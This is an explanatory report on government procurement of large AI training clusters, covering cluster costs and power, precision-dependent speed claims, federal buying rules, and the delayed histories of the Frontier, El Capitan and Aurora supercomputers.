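# Government procurement and operation of large-scale computing for AI training

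## What a training cluster requires and how a US agency buys a computer

Government procurement of computing for AI training means a state buying, building and running computer clusters large enough to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. A cluster consists of many accelerators (chips, usually graphics processing units or GPUs, that do the arithmetic of training) and a fast network that lets them work on one job. Governments have long bought some of the fastest scientific computers in the world. In the United States the main buyer is the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories use them to simulate nuclear weapons, materials and the climate. Private companies train almost all frontier models, on clusters that they own or rent from one another. Could a government, especially the US federal government, build and run a cluster capable of training such models?

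In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), governments and universities' share of total AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The actual shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their machines.

### Proposals for a government project, and the doubt about speed

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. This was the top of the commission's 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. Much of the money would go to industry rather than a state laboratory, despite the program's name. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI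 program to outpace China* describes long-term contracts and funding for leading AI companies. The commission gave no investment plan.

Other writers have gone further towards a state project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that officials in Washington would be asking by about 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the case on security grounds, arguing that private laboratories are vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. It also discusses who should own and fund a national project.

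*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computing power a US national AI project could command by the end of 2027. It assumes annual spending at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak (0.4%, now about $122 billion) or the Apollo program (0.8%, about $244 billion). The project could command the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 GPU commonly used as a unit of computing power, and would need 7.4 gigawatts to run them. The estimate assumes ample money and political support and considers mainly physical bottlenecks. It also assumes that the government would pool private companies' chips, which differs from buying new ones. It therefore does not establish whether a federal buyer, working under federal rules, could get a cluster built soon enough to be useful.

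Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the trend holds, a machine designed to match the largest site on the day of the request for bids will have about one-eleventh of the computing power of the new largest site if it opens two years later, and about one thirty-fifth if it opens three years later.

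### The parts of a cluster

In Nvidia's current design, 72 GPUs share one liquid-cooled rack and exchange data within it at very high speed. A second network connects the racks. During training, each GPU works on a slice of the model or the data and must combine its results with the others' at every step, so one slow link can delay the whole job. Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that engineers save at intervals so that a run can resume after a failure. With 100,000 chips, failures interrupt training many times a day.

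A training cluster needs pumps to carry heat out of the racks in water, substations to bring high-voltage electricity down to a usable level, and a building that can bear the weight of both. Most of the money, however, goes into the racks. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, put the cost of a 1-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, at up to $47 billion, with 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The racks alone come to about $32 billion, some 70% of the total. Power costs less than the racks but has a larger effect on the schedule. Berg and Ho note that power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build, and they expect power to be harder to speed up than the chip cluster itself.

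Power figures can be confusing because two measures are in common use. IT power is the most the computing hardware can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 20 to 50% higher.

In late November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s. The city of San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. The next four sites had between 636 and 1,037 megawatts, and between 769,000 and just over a million H100-equivalents. Newer chips each do the work of several H100s, so a site using them needs fewer chips than its H100-equivalent figure. Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts would power around 650,000 GPUs of the generation now in wide use, at roughly 1.9 kilowatts each.

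All such figures are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts on November 6. About 80% of Epoch's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An owner can also divide a site among many jobs and customers, so the site's power sets an upper limit on the cluster available for any one model.

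### Why 64-bit and 8-bit speeds do not compare

Supercomputers and AI clusters are both rated in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations a second, but the calculations differ in precision, the number of bits used for each number. Simulation codes generally need 64 bits (FP64), because rounding errors would otherwise accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks need far less precision, so training can use 16 bits or 8 (FP8), and running a finished model sometimes takes only 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so the same chip can process many more of them each second.

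TechSpot puts one Vera Rubin rack at 3.6 exaflops at 4-bit precision and 1.2 exaflops at 8-bit precision. The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year on a 64-bit test, and an exascale machine is one that exceeds one exaflop at that precision. El Capitan, the fastest US machine on the list, scores 1.809 exaflops. Because the precisions differ, these figures do not show that two Vera Rubin racks are faster than El Capitan.

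Vendors' claims can lead readers to compare computing speeds measured at different numerical precisions. In NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, Ian Buck of Nvidia said that the 5,000 exaflops of Solstice, a 100,000-GPU machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, were five times the entire TOP500 list combined. But all 500 machines together reached 19.57 exaflops in November 2026, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, which would make the ratio about 255. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because the Solstice and TOP500 figures use different precisions. Divided among 100,000 chips, 5,000 exaflops is 50 petaflops a chip (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), which is the 4-bit speed TechSpot gives for the Rubin GPU. At 8 bits, the usual low end for training, Solstice would come to about 1,700 exaflops. An earlier claim of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice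 and a smaller companion was also based on low-precision speeds, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* pointed out.

The 64-bit ranking is no better as a guide to AI capacity. Its top-ranked machine, China's LineShine, reached 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), and contains no accelerators. A government's record in building exascale machines is evidence that it can assemble and run very large computers, but that record alone does not show how large an AI cluster the same effort would have produced.

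### How a federal purchase runs

A federal agency starts by documenting a mission need, explaining what task requires a new machine and why existing ones will not do. It then asks for money in its budget request, and Congress decides whether to appropriate it. The buyer publishes a request for proposals with the technical requirements, compares the bids and awards a contract. After the vendor delivers and assembles the system, it must pass a series of acceptance tests before the buyer takes it over and pays the balance. These steps can overlap, and the details depend on the type of contract and the budget treatment.

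A company's board can approve a cluster in a single meeting, but an agency has to wait for a legislature to approve the money on its own schedule. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to apply AI to science, began with an executive order in November 2025. Eight months later, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the whole mission, which then covered 278 projects (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). At the one-year mark, its director, Darío Gil, had been pressing Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

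The contractors that run the Energy Department's national laboratories usually buy its supercomputers. The department owns the laboratories, but companies and university bodies run nearly all of them under long prime contracts, an arrangement that goes back to the Manhattan Project. The prime contract makes the contractor responsible for buying what the laboratory needs, and the contractor employs the engineers who write the specifications and later operate the machine. For example, UChicago Argonne, LLC, which operates Argonne National Laboratory under contract with the department, is the buyer in the laboratory's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which invites fixed-price bids for a compute cluster called Artemis.

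The computer vendor's agreement is therefore a subcontract. The department pays the laboratory contractor's costs, owns the machine and must approve large awards, while the rules for direct federal purchases apply mostly through the prime contract. This arrangement would help a government in a hurry, because the laboratories already have staff who have specified, bought and tested very large machines. The purchase would still be subject to Congress, since the money is federal.

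### Five milestones

Published build times are hard to compare because builders start and stop the clock at different points. Berg and Ho cite just over four months for xAI's first Colossus cluster, against 16 months for a similar project that people in the field would already find very impressive. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years. For a government machine the count may begin with a planning study, long before anyone has chosen a vendor. Five milestones put all of them on one scale:

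1. Request for proposals: the day the buyer publishes it or, where there is no competition, the day the owner decides to build.
2. Contract: the day the buyer and the main vendor sign.
3. First hardware delivered: the arrival of the first racks of the final system, leaving out test machines.
4. First full-system run: the first job that uses essentially the whole machine, which for a public supercomputer is often its TOP500 test.
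5. Opening to users: the day people outside the building team can run their own work.

Acceptance usually falls between the full-system run and the opening. Private owners rarely announce anything comparable, so acceptance cannot serve as a common date for public and private systems. Private owners often do not announce the decision to build either, and when they do not, the start of the interval is an estimate.

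### A reference purchase

An example purchase makes the contract and budget rules easier to follow. In this example, a federal buyer wants 100,000 accelerators with about 200 megawatts of IT power, and the hardware costs $5 billion and has a useful life of five years. These round figures are illustrative, though the size is realistic. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* described Solstice as a 100,000-GPU system in October 2025. In July 2026, Argonne asked industry how to build and finance a center on that scale, mostly with non-federal money, according to Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026). The laboratory expected to need at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months, a figure also reported in Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources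 for AI supercomputing center* (2026).

The power figure is about right for the GB300, the Nvidia generation before Vera Rubin. A hundred thousand GPUs fill 1,389 racks. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites a datasheet range of 132 to 140 kilowatts per rack, so the racks would draw 183 to 194 megawatts. Storage and the outer network account for most of the rest. With cooling and other overhead, the site would need 240 to 300 megawatts. By Liu's figures, the same number of Vera Rubin GPUs would need about 390 megawatts. The reference cluster has about one-sixth the IT power of Colossus 2. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, it would equal about 240,000 H100s, which would have made it the world's largest cluster by computing capacity until June 2025.

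The price per rack is less certain. Published estimates come from the broker Bernstein, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025); Morgan Stanley, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*; purchase orders of August 2026 described by the investment firm Wing; and Liu.

| Rack of 72 GPUs | Price per rack | 100,000 GPUs | Source |
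|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $3.4 million | $4.7 billion | *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* |
| GB300 | about $4 million | $5.6 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| GB300 | about $5 million | $6.9 billion | Wing |
| Vera Rubin | $7.8 million | $10.8 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Vera Rubin | $9.1 million | $12.6 billion | Mujtaba |

Five billion dollars is enough for a cluster of the oldest of the three generations, but somewhat too little for a GB300 cluster. It would not cover the Rubin chips alone, which would total $5.5 billion at Nvidia's planned price of $55,000 each. The $5 billion figure is therefore low for late 2026, and any trouble that a purchase of that size runs into under the budget rules would be worse at current prices. The figure also excludes the building, cooling and power supply, which would add about $3.5 billion at Bernstein's figure of $2.5 million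 a rack.

A five-year life for the hardware is within normal accounting practice. The big cloud companies write off such hardware over roughly five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development, in a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The investor Michael Burry thinks the economic life is nearer two or three years. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six, according to the National Law Review. In Epoch AI's cost model of a 1-gigawatt site, assuming a three-year equipment life raises the annual cost from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion. Over five years, the reference hardware loses $1 billion in value a year, or about $83 million a month, even while it sits idle awaiting power, repairs or an acceptance test.

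## Frontier and El Capitan: two exascale machines bought together

The Department of Energy bought two of its fastest supercomputers through a single request for proposals in April 2018. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is used for open science, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is used to simulate nuclear weapons. Each contract was worth about $600 million. Frontier opened to users five years after the request, and El Capitan's first full-system speed was published more than six years after it. A training cluster built on that schedule would be far behind the largest private sites when it opened, so a government planning one needs to know which steps took the most time.

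### Three laboratories, one request

The laboratories had tried this way of buying once before. Coghlan and Bland (2014), who were directing the computing projects at Argonne and Oak Ridge, described it to a Department of Energy advisory committee in March 2014 in *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership Systems*. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Livermore each needed a new machine in 2017 or 2018, and they had formed a collaboration called CORAL, after their names, to buy all three. Livermore would issue one request. The laboratories would choose two designs, sign an engineering contract for each, and then sign one purchase contract per laboratory. Oak Ridge and Argonne had to take different designs, while Livermore could take either.

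Because the laboratories bought together, vendors answered one request instead of three, and the laboratories could pool their development money and experts. Requiring two designs kept up price competition and let the laboratories switch to the other design if a technology failed, or if a vendor ran into financial trouble or lost interest in the business. The first round tested this safeguard when IBM delivered Summit to Oak Ridge and Sierra to Livermore, but Argonne never received Aurora in the form it had originally ordered.

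Eight technical review teams, each with three experts from every CORAL laboratory and one from Los Alamos or Sandia, read the bids for three weeks and then met for two days. A smaller buying team of managers, engineers and procurement staff made the choice. Price, the feasibility of the schedule and the risk attached to each supplier all counted, but the most important criterion was how fast the laboratories' own programs would run. None of the machines existed yet, so the teams had to judge that speed from projections.

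### The second round

Planning for Frontier began in early 2017, and the department let the project proceed late that year, according to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *CORAL-2 Acquisition* (2018), a notice dated 1 February, told vendors to expect a request in the first quarter. The notice lists UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory, as the contracting office.

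The Department of Energy issued its request for proposals in April 2018. Feldman (2018), in *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear*, reported a budget of up to $1.8 billion for two machines and an optional third at Argonne, or $400 million to $600 million each. Congress had not yet provided any of the money. Oak Ridge was to install its machine in the third quarter of 2021 and Livermore a year later. The machines had to run scientific programs at least 50 times as fast as the laboratories' existing systems, which the buyers thought would take at least 1.3 exaflops of peak 64-bit speed, according to The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals*. The buyers capped power at 40 megawatts per machine, the most the laboratories could supply or afford.

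Oak Ridge announced its contract with the supercomputer maker Cray and the chip maker AMD on 7 May 2019, according to *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023). Livermore chose Cray in August. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray that same year and took over both jobs. Cray was also the main subcontractor on Argonne's redesigned Aurora, so one company was building all three of the department's exascale machines, as The Next Platform pointed out. Aurora had Intel processors and the other two had AMD's, but all three used Cray's cabinets and Slingshot network. The second round therefore protected the department much better against a failed processor than against trouble at Cray.

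The first of Frontier's 74 cabinets reached Oak Ridge on 24 September 2021 and the last on 18 October, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*. A timeline in Barker's *Welcome to the February 2023 Frontier Training Workshop* (2023) shows hardware arriving from July, presumably supporting equipment. Frontier completed the TOP500 test at 1.1 exaflops on 27 May 2022. It opened to all of the laboratory's user programs on 5 April 2023, according to Melesse Vergara's *Frontier Status and Updates* (2023).

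El Capitan's later dates are less exact. According to Bertsch's *Level-2 Milestone 7907* (2022), Livermore still planned in July 2022 to deploy the machine during 2023. It entered the TOP500 list in November 2024 at 1.742 exaflops. insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) gives its efficiency as 58.89 gigaflops per watt, which implies a draw of about 30 megawatts. At first, a few outside teams ran large unclassified jobs on it. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) reports that one of these teams had six hours on the full system before El Capitan switched to classified access. That switch, the nearest equivalent to an opening date for a weapons machine, had happened by October 2025.

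| | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | April 2018 | April 2018 |
| Contract | May 2019 | August 2019 |
| First hardware delivered | 24 September 2021 | 2023 (plan of July 2022) |
| First full-system run | 27 May 2022 | by November 2024 |
| Opening to users | 5 April 2023 | by October 2025 (classified) |
| Vendors | Cray/HPE, AMD | Cray/HPE, AMD |
| Contract price | over $600 million | about $600 million |
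| Accelerators | 37,632 | 44,544 |
| Power during the speed test | 21.1 MW | about 30 MW |
| First TOP500 speed (64-bit) | 1.1 exaflops | 1.742 exaflops |

Frontier's accelerator count and power come from *Frontier* (Atchley et al., 2023). El Capitan's count is calculated from *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (2025), which lists 11,136 nodes (server units) with four accelerators each. Engineers later tuned both machines to higher speeds, and Frontier had reached 1.353 exaflops by November 2024.

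### What the money covered

El Capitan's price was $500 million for hardware and $100 million for non-recurring engineering, the development work that a buyer pays for before the product exists. Frontier's split was nearly the same, according to The Next Platform. The Frontier contract covered technology development, a support center to help scientists adapt their programs, several early-delivery systems, the main machine and some years of maintenance. Atchley and colleagues estimate in *Frontier* that memory took more than a quarter of the system's cost and storage about 15%. Prices had risen steeply with each generation. Oak Ridge paid $99 million for Titan, which entered service in 2012, and about $205 million for Summit.

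The usual figure of $600 million for Frontier understates what it cost to get the machine running, because the published contents of the Cray contract don't include the building work. To make room for 40 megawatts of cooling, Oak Ridge demolished 30 offices, eight laboratories and a 20,000-square-foot data center. Crews put up 2.5 miles of new power lines and gutted the hall that had housed Titan. According to Barker, more than 200 electrical and mechanical workers took part. The department also paid separately for much of the software, through the Exascale Computing Project.

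The department's rule of thumb is that electricity costs $1 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, Frontier's electricity would cost about $21 million a year at the power it drew in its speed test, and El Capitan's about $30 million. Over five years, El Capitan's electricity would cost $150 million, or 30% of the hardware price. These figures exclude staff, and the Oak Ridge computing facility had about 90 people working on Frontier.

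These prices are a poor guide to what an AI cluster costs today. El Capitan's hardware cost about $11,200 per accelerator, including the network and storage, while the reference purchase allows $50,000 each. Newer and larger chips explain part of the gap. Vendors also had reasons to offer the laboratories good terms. The Next Platform observed that such contracts help fund products that vendors then sell to other customers at much higher margins, and in 2019 AMD needed to build a reputation in this market. A federal buyer in 2026 would be competing for chips with companies that order far more of them.

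The reference cluster would have a little over twice as many accelerators as El Capitan, but its hardware would cost ten times as much and it would use nearly seven times the power. The laboratories' experience with large networks and testing applies fairly directly to a cluster of that size, but their experience with power supply and finance is at a much smaller scale.

### How the contracts divided the risk

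Frontier's buyers were ordering processors that AMD had not yet built. As Coghlan and Bland explained, the CORAL contracts postponed the speed guarantee until both sides knew more. If the buyers had demanded a guarantee at signing, a careful vendor would have promised little or charged heavily for the risk of missing it, while having no guarantee at all would have left the whole risk with the laboratory.

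The request contained few mandatory requirements and many targets. A bid that missed a mandatory requirement was disqualified, but a bidder could leave out a target and still compete. Each target was a performance level that both parties reasonably believed the vendor could reach if the engineering work succeeded. The laboratory paid for that work under a separate contract tied to the build contract. Once the results were in, the two sides made a go/no-go decision. A "go" turned the targets into binding requirements. After a "no-go", the laboratory would have lost the engineering money and the time already spent, but it would not have had to pay for the machine.

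Oak Ridge followed this pattern with Frontier. It gave Cray one contract to build the machine and another to prototype and test key technologies. Oak Ridge and HPE agreed to go ahead in 2020, about a year before delivery. The vendor had development money from the start and did not have to guarantee an untested chip in 2019, and the laboratory could withdraw until it had seen test results.

When Livermore signed the contract for El Capitan in August 2019, it had not decided whose processors or accelerators the machine would use. If a chip was late or underperformed, Cray could change the number of nodes to reach the promised speed of more than 1.5 exaflops. Livermore chose AMD early in 2020, and the expected peak rose by about a third, to more than 2 exaflops, with no change in the budget. The Next Platform attributed the gain to the late choice, but suspected that Livermore had also allowed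 the machine to draw more power. The 2020 plan paired each processor with four separate accelerators, but the finished machine uses AMD's MI300A, which combines both in one package.

Both contracts also provided for small early systems on which staff and scientists could find problems before the main machine arrived. Oak Ridge's was Crusher, a machine of one and a half cabinets, and by March 2022 four research projects had tuned their programs on it, according to insideHPC's *Oak Ridge* (2022). For Livermore's rzVernal, Bertsch gives the date of each step:

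| Step | Date in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Delivery | 22 February |
| Integration complete | 25 March |
| Acceptance | 29 April |
| Limited access for users | 2 May |
| Milestone complete (a user had run a weapons-program code) | 28 June |

rzVernal had 40 compute nodes with 160 accelerators in one partly filled rack, and it still took 66 days to get from delivery to acceptance. Users followed three days later. The accelerators were MI250Xs, the chip in Frontier, because the MI300 was not ready. Livermore's programmers were therefore preparing for El Capitan on the previous generation, which was close enough for most of the work.

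Acceptance testing was the last safeguard, and it included real scientific programs as well as benchmarks. The CORAL laboratories planned to judge the system as a whole rather than fail it on a single missed target. Once in service, Frontier also had to meet performance targets, including availability for at least 85% of scheduled time in its first year. *2023 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2024) reports that it achieved 99.65% from April to December 2023.

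The contracts offered little protection against a shortage of parts. In May 2021, two months before the planned delivery, HPE showed Oak Ridge a list of 150 essential parts that it could not find anywhere. Most of the processors and other expensive components had been secured under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but cheap parts such as voltage regulators and oscillators had run out during the pandemic. HPCwire (2022) reported that about 2 million of Frontier's 59 million parts were unavailable from their regular makers. HPE assigned ten people to the search full-time, and the first cabinet shipped about two months late.

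### Frontier's long repair

HPE had tested every node at the factory, but the complete machine was first assembled at Oak Ridge. The laboratory had hoped to have it working in November 2021. By February 2022 the parts ran well individually but not together, and about 50 engineers from Oak Ridge, HPE and AMD began working 16-hour shifts, seven days a week. On 13 May, the deadline for the next TOP500 list, their best result was 614 petaflops, little more than half their target.

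Power readings helped the team trace the problem. A normal test run draws a burst of power that tapers off slowly, but Frontier's draw spiked and collapsed every four minutes, and only when all the nodes ran together. Phil Roth, a performance analyst, plotted message times and found that messages from higher-numbered processors took longer. A debugging option in a software library, switched on by default, made each receiving processor search the list of addresses from the beginning for every message. Nobody would have noticed the delay with only a few hundred processors. After the team turned the option off, the next run reached 939.8 petaflops, and a day later Frontier passed one exaflop.

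Frontier was still not ready for users after its exascale run on 27 May. The run had followed a night of crashes, and hardware kept failing through the summer and autumn. In October the program director, Justin Whitt, told insideHPC that the average time between failures on such a system "is hours, it's not days", which he considered normal for a machine of that size (*Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge*, 2022). His team was checking that the failures had no common cause and was still tuning the machine to run a wide range of programs well.

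Jobs often failed without an obvious cause. Oak Ridge's staff wrote 13 tests, based on scientific programs and benchmarks, that could check each node separately or all 9,408 at once. In more than 4 million runs, the tests found dozens of defective components that the standard health checks had missed. Abraham and colleagues report that nodes failed more often than the laboratory had expected. Whitt had expressed less concern at the time.

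The laboratory accepted Frontier in December 2022, between six and seven months after the exascale run. It had planned to start full operations on 1 January, but in February the vendor and staff were still finishing Orion, the shared storage system, and users then had to wait for a final test. Full operations began three months late. Some scientists had access much sooner. One team simulating particle accelerators used nearly the whole machine in July 2022.

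Frontier continued to have failures after it was accepted. Atchley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that its resilience was not much better than one failure every four hours, with memory and power supplies the main causes. The operations report for the same year gives 1,621 hours between unplanned outages, but it counts only outages of the entire system. It leaves out failures of single nodes, which can kill a job running across the whole machine. The four-hour figure is therefore more relevant to AI training runs that use the whole machine.

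### Where the time went

| Interval | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Request to contract | 13 months | 16 months |
| Contract to first hardware | 29 months | 41–52 months |
| First hardware to full run | 8 months | 11–22 months |
| Full run to opening | 10 months | about 11 months at most |

El Capitan's two middle rows assume that the first racks arrived at some point in 2023, as Livermore planned.

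Choosing a vendor and negotiating the contract took 22% of Frontier's five years. Waiting for hardware took almost half, mostly while AMD finished its chips and HPE built the cabinets. The parts shortage added two or three months to that wait. Installation and debugging up to the exascale run took 13%, and repairs, acceptance and storage took the remaining 17%. At El Capitan, the request and contract took about a fifth of the time to the first full-system result, and waiting for hardware took more than half.

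On these figures, procurement rules did not cause most of the delay, and may not have caused even 13 months of it. Frontier was already scheduled for the third quarter of 2021 in the April 2018 request, and the first cabinet arrived in the last week of that quarter. If the contract had been signed a year earlier, Oak Ridge would have waited longer for the same chips, unless earlier funding could have sped up AMD's work. The later delays came from missing parts, failing hardware and unfinished storage. El Capitan fell more than a year behind its original schedule, and all of that delay came after Livermore had signed the contract. The MI300 chip was probably a major cause, since Bertsch was still describing it as "next generation" two months before the machine's original installation date.

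The case against the federal process is stronger if it counts planning as well as the 13 months from request to signing. Planning began more than a year before the request, so the work before signing took about 27 months in all, just over a third of the time from the start of planning to Frontier's opening. The schedule also had to fit the budget, because at the time of the request the money depended on what Congress would decide for fiscal years 2021 and 2022. A buyer with money already available might have asked for a smaller machine sooner, built from chips already on sale. But the laboratories wanted a fiftyfold improvement within 40 megawatts, which no chip on the market in 2018 could deliver.

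Oak Ridge began building the 40-megawatt site in 2018, before it had a contract, and had cleared and refitted the old Titan hall by the time the cabinets arrived. Scientists rewrote their programs, few if any of which could have used an exascale machine in 2019. None of this work delayed the opening, because it took place while the chips were being developed.

An AI cluster built from chips already in production would not need the 29 months that Frontier took between contract and delivery. Without them, Frontier's schedule shrinks to 31 months, and the 13 months of procurement become about 40% of it. Epoch AI has found that the computing power of the largest private site doubles every seven months, so it would almost double twice during procurement. Preparing the building could also delay the cluster, since there would no longer be a long wait for chips in which to do it. Oak Ridge had about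 three years to prepare 40 megawatts, and the reference cluster's hardware alone would draw about five times as much.

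## Aurora: a machine promised for 2018

Argonne National Laboratory ordered Aurora for delivery in 2018, in the joint purchase that also produced Summit and Sierra. Researchers did not get general access to it until early 2025. By then Intel had cancelled the chip in the first design and delivered the chip in the second about two years late, and the announced price had risen from $200 million to more than $500 million. Frontier and El Capitan also waited for unfinished chips, but Aurora depended on Intel alone for nearly everything, and Intel's manufacturing problems delayed it twice.

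### The first order

In April 2015 the Department of Energy announced a $200 million deal for two Intel machines at Argonne. Theta, at 8.5 petaflops, would arrive in 2016 so that scientists could start adapting their programs. Aurora would follow in 2018 with 180 petaflops. It would be 18 times as fast as Argonne's existing machine, Mira, while using 2.7 times the power. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Introducing Aurora*, the whole scientific community would have access to Aurora.

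Intel was the prime contractor, and Cray was to build the machines as its subcontractor. insideHPC (2015) attributed this unusual arrangement to the rules of the joint purchase, which allowed only chip vendors to bid. IBM and Nvidia had already won the other two machines, so the two-design rule left Intel as the likely winner of the third. Intel would supply the processors, the Omni-Path network and the file system. Intel's launch slides, *Ushering in a New Era* (2015), describe a planned system of more than 50,000 nodes drawing 13 megawatts, with an option to expand to 450 petaflops.

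The processor, Knights Hill, did not exist yet. It belonged to Intel's Xeon Phi line, which put dozens of small processor cores on one chip, and Intel planned to make it on a new 10-nanometer manufacturing process (smaller numbers denote newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area). WikiChip gives 2016 as the original delivery date for Knights Hill and 2017 as the revised one. The manufacturing process was also late, and in October 2017 Feldman, in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System*, did not expect the first 10-nanometer chips until 2018.

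The department disclosed at an advisory committee meeting in late September that it was rewriting the Aurora contract. Intel did not announce the end of Knights Hill until November, but TOP500 reported a wide belief that trouble with the chip had forced the contract change. VentureBeat instead reported that Intel dropped the first plan after China announced that it would build an exascale machine by 2020, and The Next Platform argued that the rise of AI had made Argonne doubt a design with so many modest processors. Both developments may have influenced the new design, but neither would have stopped Intel from delivering the old one in 2018.

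### Why the department kept Intel

Under the new plan, Aurora would exceed one exaflop. Delivery moved to the first quarter of 2021 and full acceptance to early 2022. The department would pay for two years of development work on hardware and system software under a separate engineering contract. Feldman reported that the department's review committee praised the "bold strategy" and saw "a credible path to success".

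The department could have cancelled the order and asked for new bids. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that this would have delayed the machine further, and scientists had been counting on it for 2018. A new competition might also have produced a third machine with the same chips as Summit and Sierra, which the two-design rule was meant to prevent. At the time, the department was paying six companies a total of $258 million over three years to develop different approaches to exascale computing. Money already committed to Intel may have been another motive, but DatacenterDynamics explained the decision by the further delay.

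Domestic manufacturing later became a prominent argument. Intel was the last large US company to both design and make its own processors, and it promised three kinds of chips for the exascale Aurora from factories in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico, according to the Deccan Herald. AMD relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make the chips for Frontier and El Capitan. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, warned in 2020 that foreign-made microelectronics could contain back doors and malicious code.

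DatacenterDynamics, citing HPCwire, noted that some people at the department were unhappy with Intel as prime contractor and Cray as subcontractor. The American Institute of Physics reported that a House spending bill raised the concern that the exascale plan had changed a great deal "without an appropriately defined cost and performance baseline". The bill told the department to produce one, but also provided the $20 million increase the department had requested for Argonne's computing facility. The Next Platform's *Plans for First Exascale Supercomputer in U.S. Released* identified technical risks in choosing an architecture that nobody had seen for the country's first exascale machine and in bringing the date forward from 2023 to 2021.

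The House had a good point about the baseline. When the department announced the new contract on 18 March 2019, Argonne National Laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer* gave the price as more than $500 million, two and a half times the original figure. The machine was also to be more than five times as fast, so the increase was not unreasonable in itself. But Intel did not have to compete for the larger order, so the department gave up the strongest check on whether the new price and date were realistic.

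The amendment also left Aurora again dependent on a new manufacturing process at Intel, even though the project had lost its first processor largely because Intel's factories were late with one.

### The second chip

Most of the new Aurora's speed would come from Ponte Vecchio, a GPU that Intel planned to assemble from dozens of small pieces of silicon. The key piece needed Intel's 7-nanometer process. In July 2020 Intel's chief executive, Robert Swan, said the process was 12 months behind because it yielded too few working chips, and that other companies might make some of the parts. Intel now expected to deliver Ponte Vecchio in late 2021 or early 2022, after Aurora itself was due.

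In insideHPC's *DOE Under Secretary Dabbar's Exascale Update* (2020), Paul Dabbar, the department's under secretary for science, confirmed that Frontier would come first and was confident that Aurora would be "right behind Oak Ridge". Aurora opened almost two years after Frontier. In the meantime, Argonne bought Polaris, an HPE machine with AMD processors, so that scientists could prepare their Aurora programs. *Department of Energy, Hewlett Packard Enterprises unveil Polaris supercomputer* puts its expected speed at 44 petaflops, up to four times that of Argonne's other machines at the time. This was a quarter of the speed that Argonne had expected to have in 2018.

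Argonne had waited for an all-American machine but did not get one, because outside factories made some of Ponte Vecchio's parts. By October 2021 crews had begun installing Aurora, and Intel's new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told The Next Platform that the chip was so far ahead of its contractual targets that the machine would exceed two exaflops at peak. The finished GPUs were slower than he had implied. Intel rated a standalone Ponte Vecchio at 52 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second), but the ones in Aurora run at 31.5, or 61% of that. The Next Platform assumed heat was the reason. Intel made up the difference with more hardware. The 2021 plan was for a little over 9,000 nodes with six GPUs each, but Aurora has 10,624 nodes and 63,744 GPUs, for a peak of 2.007 exaflops.

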